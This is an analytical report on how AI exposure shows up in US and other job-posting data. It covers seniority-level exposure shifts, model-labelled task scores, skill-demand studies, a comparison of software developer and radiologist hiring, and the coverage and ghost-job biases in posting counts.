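Exposure and the pattern of change both differ by seniority:

| Postings | Average exposure | Job mix | Task content | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 0.582 | 71% | 24% | 5% |
| Intermediate | 0.381 | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Junior | 0.426 | 60% | 18% | 22% |

The low score for intermediate jobs is partly due to labelling. Lightcast marks a posting as junior or senior only if the text clearly indicates it, and the researchers count everything else as intermediate. That group makes up 87% of the sample and includes cooks and truck drivers as well as mid-career accountants.

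Senior postings also tend to score higher than junior ones within the same occupation. The score measures time saved, not people replaced, so this doesn't rule out AI replacing beginners first. A chief engineer who spends much of the week on plans, reports and analysis could save many hours with AI, and the company would still want someone with experience to judge the results.

Senior hiring changed earlier, mainly through a shift in which jobs employers advertised. By the second quarter of 2022, employers had begun to move senior hiring towards less exposed jobs. ChatGPT came out later that year, so it can't have started this shift.

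For junior jobs as a whole, job mix was also the largest part, with most of the change coming from which jobs employers advertised. Task content accounted for a smaller share than in either of the other groups, but the interaction was larger because employers often expanded junior hiring in the same cells where exposure was falling. In highly exposed occupations, exposure fell more in junior postings than in the other two groups, which is some evidence that employers are changing entry-level work.

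### Exposure rose before it fell

Average exposure did not decline steadily as AI spread:

| Quarter | Exposure relative to 2021 |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2022 | +0.017 |
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | +0.003 |
| Second quarter of 2023 | −0.002 |
| Third quarter of 2023 | −0.018 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −0.006 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −0.020 |

Nearly 40% of the fall between early 2022 and the third quarter of 2023 had happened by the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. Changes in the mix of jobs advertised drove the early rise, and most of this pattern seems to reflect the boom and slump in hiring for office and technology jobs.

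To test this, Wang, Wei and Wang repeated the calculation within each industry and held the industries' sizes fixed. The job-mix effect was smaller but had the same timing, so a slump confined to technology and finance companies doesn't fully explain it. But like the Dallas estimates, this comparison doesn't remove the effect of the boom and slump in programmer hiring at other companies.

The timing of the task-content effect is better evidence of AI's influence. The effect stayed close to zero until the third quarter of 2023, then turned negative, when employers had already begun to buy AI tools. It was also about the same size within industries. The researchers point out that OpenAI had just launched ChatGPT Enterprise, but they don't claim that the product caused the change.

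Still, almost half of the fall in average exposure from its 2022 peak came in that one quarter. OpenAI launched the enterprise version in August, so employers would have had only a few weeks to buy it, reorganise the work and rewrite their advertisements. More than half of the shortfall disappeared over the following year, while AI use kept growing. The sudden drop could also come from a change in the websites Lightcast covers or in how its software codes postings.

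### A new description or a new job

Suppose a bank used to ask for an adviser to "draft emails to clients" and now asks for one to "build relationships with clients". GPT-5-nano would probably label the first task E1 and the second E0, even though the adviser may write just as many emails as before.

Employers' use of AI to write advertisements is one possible reason for such changes. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for statistical signs of AI writing in 304 million LinkedIn postings. By October 2023, they found it in about 3–4% of all postings and 5–10% of those from small employers. The rise began in the first half of 2023, shortly before the effect on task content appeared.

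AI-written text was probably too rare to explain that effect in 2023. If AI wrote 3% of postings, each of those would have to score about 0.17 lower than a version written by a person to reduce the average by 0.005, which is a lot for a difference in style. But the data end in October 2023, and AI could have written far more of the postings published in 2024 and 2025.

A change in which employers are hiring can also look like a change in duties. Suppose two insurers each advertise ten analyst jobs, with postings that score 0.7 at the first insurer and 0.5 at the second. If the first insurer cuts its advertising to five jobs, the average for the cell falls from 0.60 to 0.57, although neither insurer has changed its job descriptions. Wang, Wei and Wang would record this as a change in task content, because their cells don't distinguish between employers. Following the same firms over time would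 show how much of the measured change comes from employers redesigning jobs.

### Errors by the models

The models' mistakes matter less for changes over time than for levels. If GPT-5-nano scores all tasks 0.1 too high in every year, the error cancels out. But mistakes concentrated in one kind of task can bias the trend if employers start to mention that task less often. For example, if the model scores only clerical tasks 0.1 too high, and these drop from 30% to 20% of all tasks, the error alone lowers measured average exposure by 0.01, which is two-thirds of the fall in the study.

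Such errors are most likely for clerical tasks. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compared exposure scores from several language models and found the most disagreement on administrative and clerical duties. Older models also scored tasks about 0.1 lower than their successors did.

Wang, Wei and Wang checked their results against the scores by Eloundou and colleagues, and the averages for each occupation were highly correlated. This suggests that the models can distinguish between very different occupations, such as writer and dishwasher, but it doesn't show whether they can detect a change of 0.005 within an occupation. The researchers also don't report having people check a sample of the labels.

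Checking the labels with more AI models would not necessarily help. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which presents a new exposure index, asked three other AI models to judge disputed labels and warns that their agreement may only show that they share the same beliefs. It recommends having annotators with experience in the occupations label a random sample of disputed tasks. A similar test on a few hundred postings from 2021 and 2025 would make the task-content result much more convincing.

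### Evidence from workers and from China

Data from outside job postings offer some support for the idea that employers are reorganising work. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard's study of chatbots at Danish firms, found that employers had changed workers' tasks and added new ones, such as checking AI output and integrating AI into the firm's work. The study could rule out effects on earnings and hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch, which suggests that tasks can change well before pay does.

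British workers reported less change in the content of their jobs. In the surveys that Henseke and colleagues used, average exposure rose by 4.5 percentile points between 2017 and 2023–24. Almost all of the rise came from people moving into more exposed occupations. This suggests that tasks had changed little by the later survey, but it doesn't contradict a later change, because AI had barely reached many workplaces at that point.

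*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* finds that job mix in China also shifted away from exposed occupations, but task content became slightly more exposed. Chinese employers may be adding work that people do with AI while American employers drop work that AI can do. But effects this small are at least as likely to depend on the models and on how researchers define a cell. The shift in job mix is the safer finding because it appears in both countries.

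### Simpler jobs and more demanding ones

A job that loses some of its tasks to automation could become easier or harder, depending on which tasks remain. *Displacement or Complementarity?* (Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan, 2025) found both outcomes, with employers asking for less skill in structured office jobs that AI could automate and for more complex skills in jobs where people work with AI.

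SUFE's *Enhance or Eliminate?* (2026), a reposted Harvard Business School article about the research, gives more detail. The researchers used ChatGPT to rate over 19,000 tasks in more than 900 occupations. They treated an occupation as suited to complementary use if it combined tasks that AI can do with tasks that need a person. Microbiologists, financial analysts and clinical neuropsychologists are examples. They then examined postings from 2019 to March 2025, which covered nearly all US vacancies:

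| | Jobs prone to automation | Jobs suited to complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| Number of postings | Down 13% | Up 20% |
| Skills requested | 7% fewer | More AI skills, such as prompt writing |

The results for the number of postings have the same weakness as other comparisons that start with ChatGPT's release. Postings fell most in finance and technology, which were already cutting back.

The fall in skill requirements is harder to explain by a slump, because employers tend to raise their requirements in a slump, which should have made the lists of skills longer. The shorter lists in the jobs most open to automation are consistent with software having taken over part of the work. But a 7% fall is only about one skill in 14, and a list can get shorter without the job getting easier.

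These findings support a modified version of the older view of automation. Structured office work is losing both openings and tasks, while several highly educated professions are gaining them. The researchers grouped jobs by the kind of tasks they involve, not by education, so the losing group would include some graduate jobs made up largely of structured tasks.

Other studies of skills have similar findings. Burning Glass Institute's *Beyond the Binary* reports that skills exposed to automation were 16% more likely than other skills to see demand decline. If demand fell for half of the other skills, for example, it would have fallen for 58% of the exposed ones and held steady or grown for the remaining 42%. In *Generative AI Adoption and Higher Order Skills*, a working paper on 378 US public companies, postings for roles that use tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot had 36.7% higher requirements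 for cognitive skills. That comparison alone doesn't show that the tools made the work more demanding, because companies may have introduced them first in jobs that already were.

### Management and digital skills before ChatGPT

Before generative AI arrived, employers were already changing the skills they asked for. Green (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in the labour market*, studied online vacancies in ten OECD countries up to 2022. He excluded vacancies that asked for AI skills, so the results concern people who might use AI rather than those who build it.

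In workplaces more exposed to AI, the share of vacancies asking for management, business, digital or cognitive skills fell by over 3 percentage points relative to less exposed workplaces, according to *How is AI changing the way workers perform their jobs*, an OECD summary of the research. The average workplace posted about 20 vacancies, so the fall amounts to less than one vacancy per workplace. Only the data for the English-speaking countries cover the decade over which the summary says this change happened. The data for the seven European countries other than Britain start in 2018–19.

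Looking at occupations instead of workplaces gives the opposite result. Green found that the share of vacancies listing at least one emotional, cognitive or digital skill rose by 8 percentage points in the most exposed occupations. Demand for such skills also rose in less exposed occupations, which suggests a general move towards digital work. Comparing workplaces in the same industry and of similar size removes much of that trend, so the small decline found across workplaces is the better estimate of AI's effect.

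The OECD summary gives the example of an insurer whose sales agents used to check customer files at random for problems. After the company introduced an AI tool that picked out the files needing attention, the agents spent less time on analysis and more time talking to customers. An advertisement for the same job might then list fewer financial skills and more social ones.

"Management skills" in these data include budgeting and accounting, and "business skills" include clerical work, so a fall in demand for them doesn't mean that companies wanted fewer managers. The "management" factor in the oil and gas study had the same problem. *Skill Deprioritization*, a later study in the journal *Management Science*, found that after generative AI appeared, firms reduced their demand for some of the skills used to organise work. The effect grew stronger after the release of GPT-4.

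### Whose skills changed most

If AI and other software mainly affect skilled work, the requirements for skilled jobs should change fastest. Deming and Noray found this pattern in 2020 when they measured how often employers asked for each skill in an occupation and added up the changes over time. Requirements changed most in science, engineering and technology jobs.

Tong, Wu and Evans (2025), in *Lower-skilled occupations face greater upskilling pressure in U.S. job ads*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same data source, using 167 million postings from 2010 to 2018 across 721 occupations. They objected that the earlier method counts all new skills equally. A programmer who switches programming languages is learning something much closer to their existing skills than a worker who mixes ingredients in a food factory and now has to use a database.

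To measure how different two skills are, the researchers trained a model on the skills that appear together in postings. It represents each of 15,182 skills as a list of 200 numbers, and skills employers often request together get similar lists. For each occupation, they averaged the lists for its core skills, the 5% employers requested most often, in 2010 and again in 2018. They measured the occupation's change as one minus the cosine similarity of the two averages.

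The two methods rank the same pair of jobs in opposite order:

| Occupation | Sum of changes in frequency | Change allowing for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 7.453 | 0.017 |
| Food batchmakers | 2.708 | 0.082 |

By the new measure, the food workers' requirements changed nearly five times as much. (The paper's stated difference, 144% more, doesn't match these figures.) Among broad occupational groups, requirements changed most in farming, construction and extraction, and transport, and least in management, finance and computing. The manual jobs became more skilled, and the gap between them and higher-skilled jobs narrowed.

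This result is mainly about jobs that list few skills, rather than jobs with low education requirements or low pay. The correlation between change and the number of core skills in an occupation is −0.66, compared with about −0.18 for education and −0.13 for pay. Based on the squares of these correlations, the number of skills can account for 44% of the variation, education for about 3% and pay for under 2%. Education is therefore a weak predictor of how much a particular occupation changed, and jobs that require a master's degree or doctorate changed more than those that require a bachelor's.

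Replacing one skill also changes the average more when a job's list is short. If a job has two core skills that are alike and one is replaced with something completely unrelated, the measured change is 0.29. With ten such skills, the change is 0.006, although the worker has one unfamiliar thing to learn in either case. To address this problem, Tong and colleagues tried another measure that uses only the largest changes in skills. Lower-skilled jobs still changed more, so the length of the lists doesn't explain the whole result.

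More recent European data show a different pattern. *When jobs change* (2026) used about 70 million online vacancies from 2019 to 2023 and found that science, engineering and technology jobs changed most and lower-skilled manual jobs least. The results may differ from those of the American study because the mix of period and region is different, or because of whether the measure accounts for how different skills are from one another. Workers in the fast-changing European jobs were more likely to lack some of the skills they needed, which suggests that the new requirements in technical jobs were not all easy to learn.

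The Indeed Hiring Lab found that demand for digital skills in six Asia-Pacific economies grew most between 2019 and 2024 in occupations that had previously needed few of them, such as those in sports, education and construction. Teachers normally need a degree, so these occupations were not all low-skilled.

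## Software developers and radiologists

Averages across hundreds of occupations can hide opposite changes in individual professions. Forecasters expected AI to take over much of the work of both software developers and radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Both jobs require long training and involve much work on a screen. In June 2026, US employers were still advertising over a quarter fewer software jobs than before the pandemic, while professional radiology bodies in the United States and Britain were reporting shortages of radiologists.

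### Developer postings since 2020

The jobs site Indeed publishes a daily index of US postings for software developers, set to 100 on 1 February 2020. The index peaked at more than 200 in early 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025), a newsletter article for software engineers, found no other field on Indeed in which postings had more than doubled, though banking came close. By 7 February 2025, the software index had fallen to 66, according to FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

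The index has since recovered a little, while postings for all jobs have declined:

| Date | Software postings | All postings | Software relative to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| February 2025 | 66 | 110 | 0.60 |
| Early 2026 | 71 | 104 | 0.68 |
| June 2026 | 73 | 101 | 0.72 |

Indeed Hiring Lab reports that software postings rose by almost 15% between 24 February 2025 and June 2026. It chose that starting date because Anthropic launched Claude Code, a tool that can carry out programming tasks with little supervision, at about that time. But postings were falling quickly that month, so the rise measured from 7 February is only about 10%.

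The recovery may already have paused. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), which tracks openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide, reported in November that demand for engineers had stalled. Demand for product managers, who decide what the engineers should build, was stronger. These figures leave out the banks, retailers and hospitals that also employ developers, so the stall may not apply to all software jobs.

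### Five explanations for the fall

Over-hiring during the pandemic is the simplest explanation. Suppose a company advertises 100 developer jobs in a normal year and 160 a year during a two-year boom. It ends up with 120 extra developers. If it then advertises 65 jobs a year, it will take about three and a half years to return to its usual staffing. We would expect postings to drop well below 100 and recover once the surplus had gone, which is roughly what has happened. Laura Ullrich, Indeed's director of economic research, told CIO Dive that overstaffing during the boom was part of the reason for weak technology hiring.

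This explanation fits banking less well. Its boom was nearly as large as software's, but in February 2025 banking and finance postings were only 7% below their level of five years earlier, compared with about 34% for software. Something else must have made the software slump deeper.

The general dispute over interest rates applies to developers too, because many of them work for companies that depend on investors' money. Software postings peaked at about the time rates began to rise in 2022, and began to recover about five months after the first cut in September 2024. In mid-2026, investors stopped expecting further cuts that year, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, and by November demand for engineers at technology companies had stalled. This timing fits the interest-rate explanation quite well, but cheaper credit should have helped other employers too, and total postings fell while software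 postings recovered.

US tax law also made developers more expensive. From 2022, companies had to deduct domestic research costs, including programmers' pay, over five years. They could deduct only 10% in the first year because the schedule started halfway through it. A start-up that earned $1 million and paid its US programmers $1 million therefore owed the 21% corporate tax on $900,000, which came to $189,000, even though it had made no profit. The burden shrank each year as deductions from earlier years accumulated, and Congress restored the full deduction for domestic research in July 2025.

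If this rule was the main cause, US postings should have fallen from 2022 and recovered from late 2025. About half of the recovery since late February 2025 did come after early December. But the recovery began before Congress changed the law, and software's share of postings had also risen in most of the large developed economies that Indeed Hiring Lab studied, though not in Germany or France. A US tax change is unlikely to have caused the increases abroad, though it may have added to the American recovery.

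Offshoring should reduce US postings and increase them in the countries that gain the work. Indeed's comparison of rich countries can't test this, because companies trying to save money would more likely hire in a country such as India. Offshoring usually takes years, so it poorly explains a fall of two-thirds in three years. The tax law also discourages it, since companies must still spread their deductions for research abroad over fifteen years. Rachitsky reports that technology jobs are concentrating in the San Francisco Bay Area, where pay is very high, and that remote work is at a record low. We would expect neither trend if employers mainly wanted cheaper developers, but some US postings may still have moved abroad.

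AI coding tools arrived too late to start the fall in software developer postings. GitHub did not sell Copilot to companies until around the end of 2022, when postings had been falling for most of a year. Raymond and Dillon's contract-date study found a 14% fall in technical postings, which is good evidence that AI contributed later, but 14% is small compared with the total decline.

Developer postings rose after tools that could do whole programming tasks became widely available in early 2025. If AI were simply replacing developers, postings should have fallen faster. The job site Indeed found a similar reversal across occupations. From May 2022 to May 2026, postings fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, but those occupations generally recovered most in the last year of that period. This comparison has no controls, and occupations where postings had fallen furthest also had the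 most room to recover.

Indeed also reports that senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and suggests that AI may favour experienced staff. The figure supports that suggestion only if senior roles made up a smaller share of existing postings. In the data that Westby and colleagues used, employers posted about two and a half senior developer jobs for every junior one, so senior roles made up about 71% of the total. Indeed may define seniority differently, but if its mix was similar, senior and junior postings grew at about the same rate. Payroll figures are better evidence of a shift away from beginners. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 20% fall in young developers' employment.

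Jobs with AI in the title, including some of the senior roles, made up 37% of the increase. Many of the people in these jobs were probably hired to build AI products, so this part of the recovery would reflect investment in AI rather than greater demand for developers because AI makes them more productive. If the investment slowed, these jobs could disappear even if the coding tools kept improving.

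Over-hiring and interest rates explain the start of the slump in developer postings better than AI does. AI probably reduced demand for some coding work from 2023 and has since increased demand for people who can build AI systems. Posting totals show only the combined effect, so we can't infer from them whether employers would want more or fewer developers without AI.

### Hinton's prediction about radiologists

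In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. In 2025, Hinton said he had been speaking only about image analysis, according to the Fortune article *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He now expects radiologists to work with AI.

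If hospitals had followed his advice and stopped taking trainees in 2016, almost no new radiologists would have qualified in the United States after 2022, because training there takes five or six years. Instead, US programmes offered 1,478 training places in 2026, 5% more than the year before, although fewer people applied, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). Radiologists' average pay rose 9% in 2025, to $571,000.

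Demand for radiologists also looks strong in job postings. RadBoard, a radiology recruitment site, counted 7,469 active US postings in May 2026, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. But RadBoard also studied 20,800 postings over 78 days and concluded that many unfilled jobs were in places where radiologists don't want to live, according to RT Medical, a radiology software vendor.

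Some of these postings are to replace radiologists who have left. The American College of Radiology reports that the share of US radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. For every 1,000 radiologists, that leaves employers 14 more people to replace each year than in 2014, even if they want no additional staff. But AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that the workforce still grew 12% between 2010 and 2025, which was about enough to keep up with the population.

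The American College of Radiology expects the shortage of radiologists to stay about the same for decades. It projects that the workforce will grow 20.9% by 2055 if radiologists keep leaving at the rate seen since the pandemic, and that demand for scans will grow 17% to 25%, depending on the type. These projections can't account for AI that doesn't yet exist, so they are weak evidence about the long run.

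Britain also has too few radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which covers every radiology department in the country, estimates that the health service needs another 2,313 full-time consultants, a shortfall of 32%, up from 29% in 2024. The number of consultants grew by 4.3% in a year, but in England complex scans, such as CT and MRI, grew by 9%. There were 11 applicants for each new training post in 2025, compared with four in 2013, so Hinton's warning doesn't seem to have put many young doctors off.

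The college represents radiologists, and its shortfall figure is based on how many it believes patients need, not how many hospitals can afford. In 2025, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze at some point, twice the share in 2024. Some newly qualified radiologists struggled to find consultant jobs despite the shortage. Anyone who counted only British job postings could mistake these budget-driven freezes for falling demand, or even for an effect of AI.

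### AI skills in hospital postings

Hospitals hired very few people with AI skills in the years after Hinton's prediction. In *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2020) used 1.84 million job postings from 4,556 US hospitals between 2015 and 2018. They counted a posting as an AI job if it required skills in artificial intelligence, machine learning or natural language processing (software that works with ordinary text).

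Only 1,479 postings qualified, or about one in 1,250. The rate was one in 174 in finance and insurance and one in 72 in the information industry. Under 3% of the hospitals had posted any AI job. Most of the AI postings were for administrative work:

| Type of hospital job | AI postings | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 105 | 1 in 10,500 |
| Administrative | 965 | 1 in 650 |
| Research | 409 | 1 in 270 |

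Goldfarb and colleagues list several possible reasons, including regulation, poor access to data and the immaturity of the technology. They also suggest that doctors with a say in hiring may have avoided technology that threatened their own jobs. Hospitals that paid doctors a salary, instead of a fee for each service, had about 2.3 times the odds of asking for AI skills in a posting. The difference came from clinical and administrative jobs, not from research jobs, where AI was less of a threat. The economists describe this evidence as only suggestive. Hospitals with salaried doctors also differ in how they are managed, and there were only 105 clinical postings in four years.

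Najafi's *The Slow Revolution* extended the study to 2023 with 13.8 million hospital postings. The share asking for AI skills rose from 0.04% in 2015 to 0.24% in 2022, then fell to 0.17% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Clinical jobs were still less likely than administrative ones to mention AI.

We can learn much more from these figures about who builds and manages AI in hospitals than about who uses it. Carey's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns* describes a RadBoard report on 4,333 US radiologist postings from early 2026, 82.4% of which did not mention AI. The report also cites a figure that 90% of hospitals have deployed some form of AI. RadBoard treats this difference as a sign of hype, but it could also mean that hospitals don't think the software is worth mentioning in a job posting.

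### Why the two professions have fared differently

Reading and reporting on scans takes up 48% of a British consultant's time. The rest goes mainly on meetings about patients' treatment, advice to other doctors and teaching. Suppose AI halved the time spent on reporting, and the other work grew in line with the number of scans. Each radiologist could then do

1 / (0.52 + 0.24) = 1.32

times as much work. Britain has 68% of the consultants that the college says it needs, so this would bring capacity to about 90% of the need. But if AI did all of the reporting, capacity would be 131% of the need, and Britain would have too many radiologists. Their other duties therefore protect them from partial automation, but perhaps not from full automation of reading scans.

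So far, British hospitals have seen much smaller savings. The college's *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that 75% of radiology departments used AI in 2025, most often to highlight features on scans. Of the departments using it for this, 13% said it had reduced their workload and 15% said it had increased it. One radiologist who responded to the census said AI slowed the reporting of stroke scans because it was often wrong and radiologists then had to explain why in the report. The census covered the previous 12 months, so it includes tools that departments had only just installed and is weak evidence of what newer systems could do.

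Developers can often check AI's work more easily than radiologists can. They can run a program and test it within minutes, whereas a hospital may not discover a missed tumour for months. AI can also correct its own code after a failed test. Testing doesn't catch every error, but it makes developers' work easier to hand over to AI than radiologists' work, even if AI is equally accurate at both.

Licensing and liability matter a lot for radiologists and hardly at all for most developers. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible if AI missed a diagnosis. A company usually doesn't need anyone's permission to replace a developer with software.

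Licensing also restricts the supply of radiologists, so their high pay and long-open postings don't prove that AI has made them more productive or more valuable. Even if AI had reduced demand somewhat, there could still be too few radiologists. Licensing helps explain why hospitals have not moved remote jobs to countries with lower pay. About half of the openings at US radiology groups owned by private equity firms can be done remotely, but a hospital that wants to be paid by Medicare still needs a licensed physician.

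Demand for scans has grown quickly. US radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools have made scans cheaper and faster to produce, though it's unknown how much of the rise this explains. In Britain, the college attributes higher demand mainly to an ageing population, new screening programmes and clinical guidelines that recommend more scans. It also says doctors order many scans that don't help patients. Most of that growth would have happened without AI, so it isn't good evidence that saving labour creates enough new work to protect jobs.

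Cheaper programming may also lead companies to order more software, which would fit the recovery in developer postings since 2025. But we would also expect a recovery after a period of over-hiring. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how much software was produced and what it cost companies to make.

Software companies can also adopt AI much faster than hospitals can. Companies already had accounts with GitHub when it began selling Copilot, and many could add it at their next contract review. Hospitals have to choose approved tools, connect them to old computer systems and train doctors to supervise them. Among British departments that introduced AI in 2025, 28% said it had raised productivity and 61% said it had made no difference. Better tools could improve these results, but hospitals would probably still take longer than software companies to adopt them.

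Job postings can test only some of these explanations. If AI takes over reading scans, advertisements for radiologists should emphasize procedures and advising other doctors more, and the text methods used for other occupations could measure that. Postings can't show how licensing affects demand, because nearly all radiologist jobs require a licence, leaving no unlicensed group for comparison. Measuring how demand responds to lower costs requires data on prices and the number of scans. Postings are also a poor measure of AI adoption, since most don't mention tools that hospitals already use.

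### What two professions can show about skilled work

Radiology has become a popular example in the argument that AI won't replace skilled workers. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) notes that technology executives at the World Economic Forum and a White House paper on AI cited it. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that most jobs are probably reasonably safe in the medium run, unless AI becomes able to do nearly everything. He compared radiologists to accountants, who moved to advisory work when spreadsheets automated their calculations.

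Radiologists show that demand for a skilled profession can remain high for a decade after AI starts to do one of its main tasks. But few other professions combine a legal monopoly on the final decision, a limited number of training places and fast-growing demand. Unlicensed graduate jobs, such as translator or market researcher, have much less protection.

The long slump in hiring of software developers shows that a degree and high pay don't protect an occupation from such slumps, but it doesn't show that AI was the cause. Because developers and radiologists differ in many ways, comparing them can't show whether licensing, demand or the type of task matters most.

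Comparing British radiologists with clinical oncologists, who treat cancer with radiotherapy and drugs, would be a better test. Both work in the same health service and need a medical licence, but AI saves oncologists more time. In 2025, 81% of cancer centres used it to outline tumours and organs before radiotherapy, and 76% of those centres said it reduced their workload. The college still estimates that Britain needs another 230 clinical oncologists. That shortage could be years old, so it doesn't prove that AI has left demand unchanged. If vacancies for oncologists now fell relative to those for radiologists, differences in licensing would be unlikely to explain it.

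## What counts of job postings leave out

A British hospital with a recruitment freeze publishes no advertisement for a radiologist, however badly it needs one. An American hospital that can't fill a post may advertise it several times. To see when such errors distort the answer about skilled jobs, we can split a count of postings into three parts:

postings = jobs to fill × share advertised online × postings per advertised job

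Researchers want to know the first part but usually observe only the product. An event study compares each occupation with its own past, so a constant error has little effect on the results. Error becomes a problem when the second or third part changes by different amounts for skilled jobs and for others.

Suppose employers want to hire 1,000 accountants and 1,000 builders every year. They advertise all the accounting jobs online, but the online share of building jobs rises from 20% to 25%. Postings for builders rise from 200 to 250, while those for accountants stay at 1,000. Demand for accountants then seems to have fallen by 20% relative to demand for builders, although neither has changed.

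### Which jobs employers advertise online

Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) point out in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* that online job advertisements over-represent large firms and highly educated workers. O'Kane writes that information technology jobs are very likely to appear online, whereas shops may rely on a sign in the window. Farming, construction and personal services are also thinly covered.

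LMI Institute's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity* describes a study that puts numbers on this. The economist Marissa Hashizume took 11.5 million expired postings from the National Labor Exchange, a non-profit network that distributes job advertisements. She compared them with the job changes that people reported in a government household survey in 2025. Most of the 22 occupational groups had similar shares of both, within two percentage points, but three stood out:

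| Occupational group | Share of postings | Share of job changes |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 14% | 5% |
| Computing and mathematics | 7% | 4% |
| Construction and extraction | 2% | 6% |

The last group includes drilling crews, so counts of oil industry postings probably lean towards engineers and office staff.

The benchmark also has problems. The survey figures add up to 183.8 million job changes in the year, but employers reported 5.2 million hires in June 2025, according to the staffing company Kelly Services. At that rate, there would be about 62 million hires a year. Some of the extra changes may be survey errors, such as people describing the same job differently from one month to the next.

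Uneven coverage distorts national totals even if the coverage of each occupation never changes. If computing postings fell by 30% and all others held steady, total postings would fall by 2.1%. Weighting computing by its share of job changes instead of its share of postings would reduce that fall to 1.2%. Posting totals exaggerate the effect of a slump in programming on the whole labour market. They also exaggerate growth in healthcare, which includes many of the most secure skilled jobs.

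Companies that collect postings report a close match with official figures. Lightcast says that since 2013 it has captured, on average, 99.1% of the monthly jobs in the official survey of openings, though it admits to gaps in construction, food preparation and the arts. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Comparing Indeed Data with Public Employment Statistics* (2024) found that Indeed's postings largely agreed with official openings and hires, in total and by sector. But a total can match because errors cancel. If professional and manual openings were equally common, a database with 150 postings for every 100 professional openings and 50 for every 100 manual ones would have the right total.

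Comparisons with other sources suggest that occupations are a weak point in postings data. An OECD working paper, *How well do online job postings match national sources*, compared Lightcast's data with official figures in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. The data matched considerably better by region than by occupation or industry. The Washington Employment Security Department found that most industries' shares of postings were within three percentage points of their shares in the official US survey, though construction's was again too low. Researchers can correct for industry by weighting postings to fit that survey, but it has no figures by occupation, so they can't make the same correction for engineers or clerks.

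Coverage also changes over time. Liu and Webber warn that the mix of jobs advertised online probably differs from year to year, which makes comparisons over long periods difficult, and they used only data from after 2022. The collector's choices can also change the mix. If Lightcast added a job board for electricians in 2024, its count of postings for electricians would jump that year. Researchers can guard against this by following firms that appear throughout the period, as Dodini and Smith did in Texas, though this leaves out new firms.

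### Advertisements that don't lead to a hire

Suppose employers publish 100 postings and hire 60 people one year, then publish 100 and hire 45 the next. Hiring has fallen by 25%, but the number of postings has not changed.

Something like this seems to have happened in the United States. Revelio Labs' *Ghost Jobs* (2023) reported that hires per posting fell from 0.75 in 2018 to below 0.5 in 2023. If the number of postings had stayed constant, hiring would have fallen by at least a third. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reports that postings per hire have risen for six years. The rise began before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole explanation, though Revelio suggests that polished AI-written applications may be making good candidates harder to identify.

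Revelio sells data on postings and workforces, so it has an interest in showing that plain counts are not enough. Its method also leaves room for error. The company looks for people who joined the same employer in the same state, role and seniority level during the month of the posting or the next five months. According to Revelio Labs' *RPLS Methodology*, it finds them in more than 100 million online profiles, adjusted for late updates and reweighted to resemble the national workforce. If a company advertises for a senior engineer but hires a junior one or promotes someone from inside, the posting has no matching hire. And if employers post the same job in more places, hires per posting fall even if they are just as intent on filling each job.

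A fall in hires per posting doesn't bias a comparison between occupations if it is equal in all of them, but if it is larger in skilled jobs, posting studies understate the damage to those jobs. For example, if postings for analysts drop by 10% and hires per posting fall from 0.60 to 0.45, hires drop by 32.5%. Measuring hires per posting separately for skilled and routine occupations would show whether this is happening.

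A more widely quoted estimate is that 30% of US job listings are "ghost jobs" that employers don't fill. MyPerfectResume's *The Ghost Job Economy* seems to have reached it by subtracting the 5.2 million hires in June 2025 from that month's 7.4 million openings. That calculation doesn't measure whether employers intend to fill the jobs, because openings are counted on one day and hires over the whole month. If employers create 100 openings a month and fill every one after six weeks, 150 are open on any given day. The same subtraction then gives a ghost rate of 33%, although every job was real.

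The rates for individual sectors are just as doubtful. Government has the highest, at nearly 60%, but taking two and a half months to fill each job would produce that rate even if every advertisement were genuine. MyPerfectResume notes that not every unfilled posting is a deliberate ghost job.

Employers also make many hires without a recorded opening. Workshift's *Job Postings Aren't Jobs* cites a finding by Steven Davis and colleagues that workplaces with no vacancies at the end of a month made over 40% of the next month's hires.

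The official survey of job openings is much less vulnerable to false advertisements because it asks employers directly. In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a check for companies that had reported the same openings at several sites. It found 69 likely cases among 91,809 survey responses from June 2021 to May 2022. Openings also rose slightly more at businesses with a single site, where this error can't occur, than at those with several. The hiring boom of 2021–22 was therefore probably real, which matters because much of the dispute over AI concerns how it ended. But the survey's response rate has fallen substantially, and the bureau hasn't yet established whether that affects the results.

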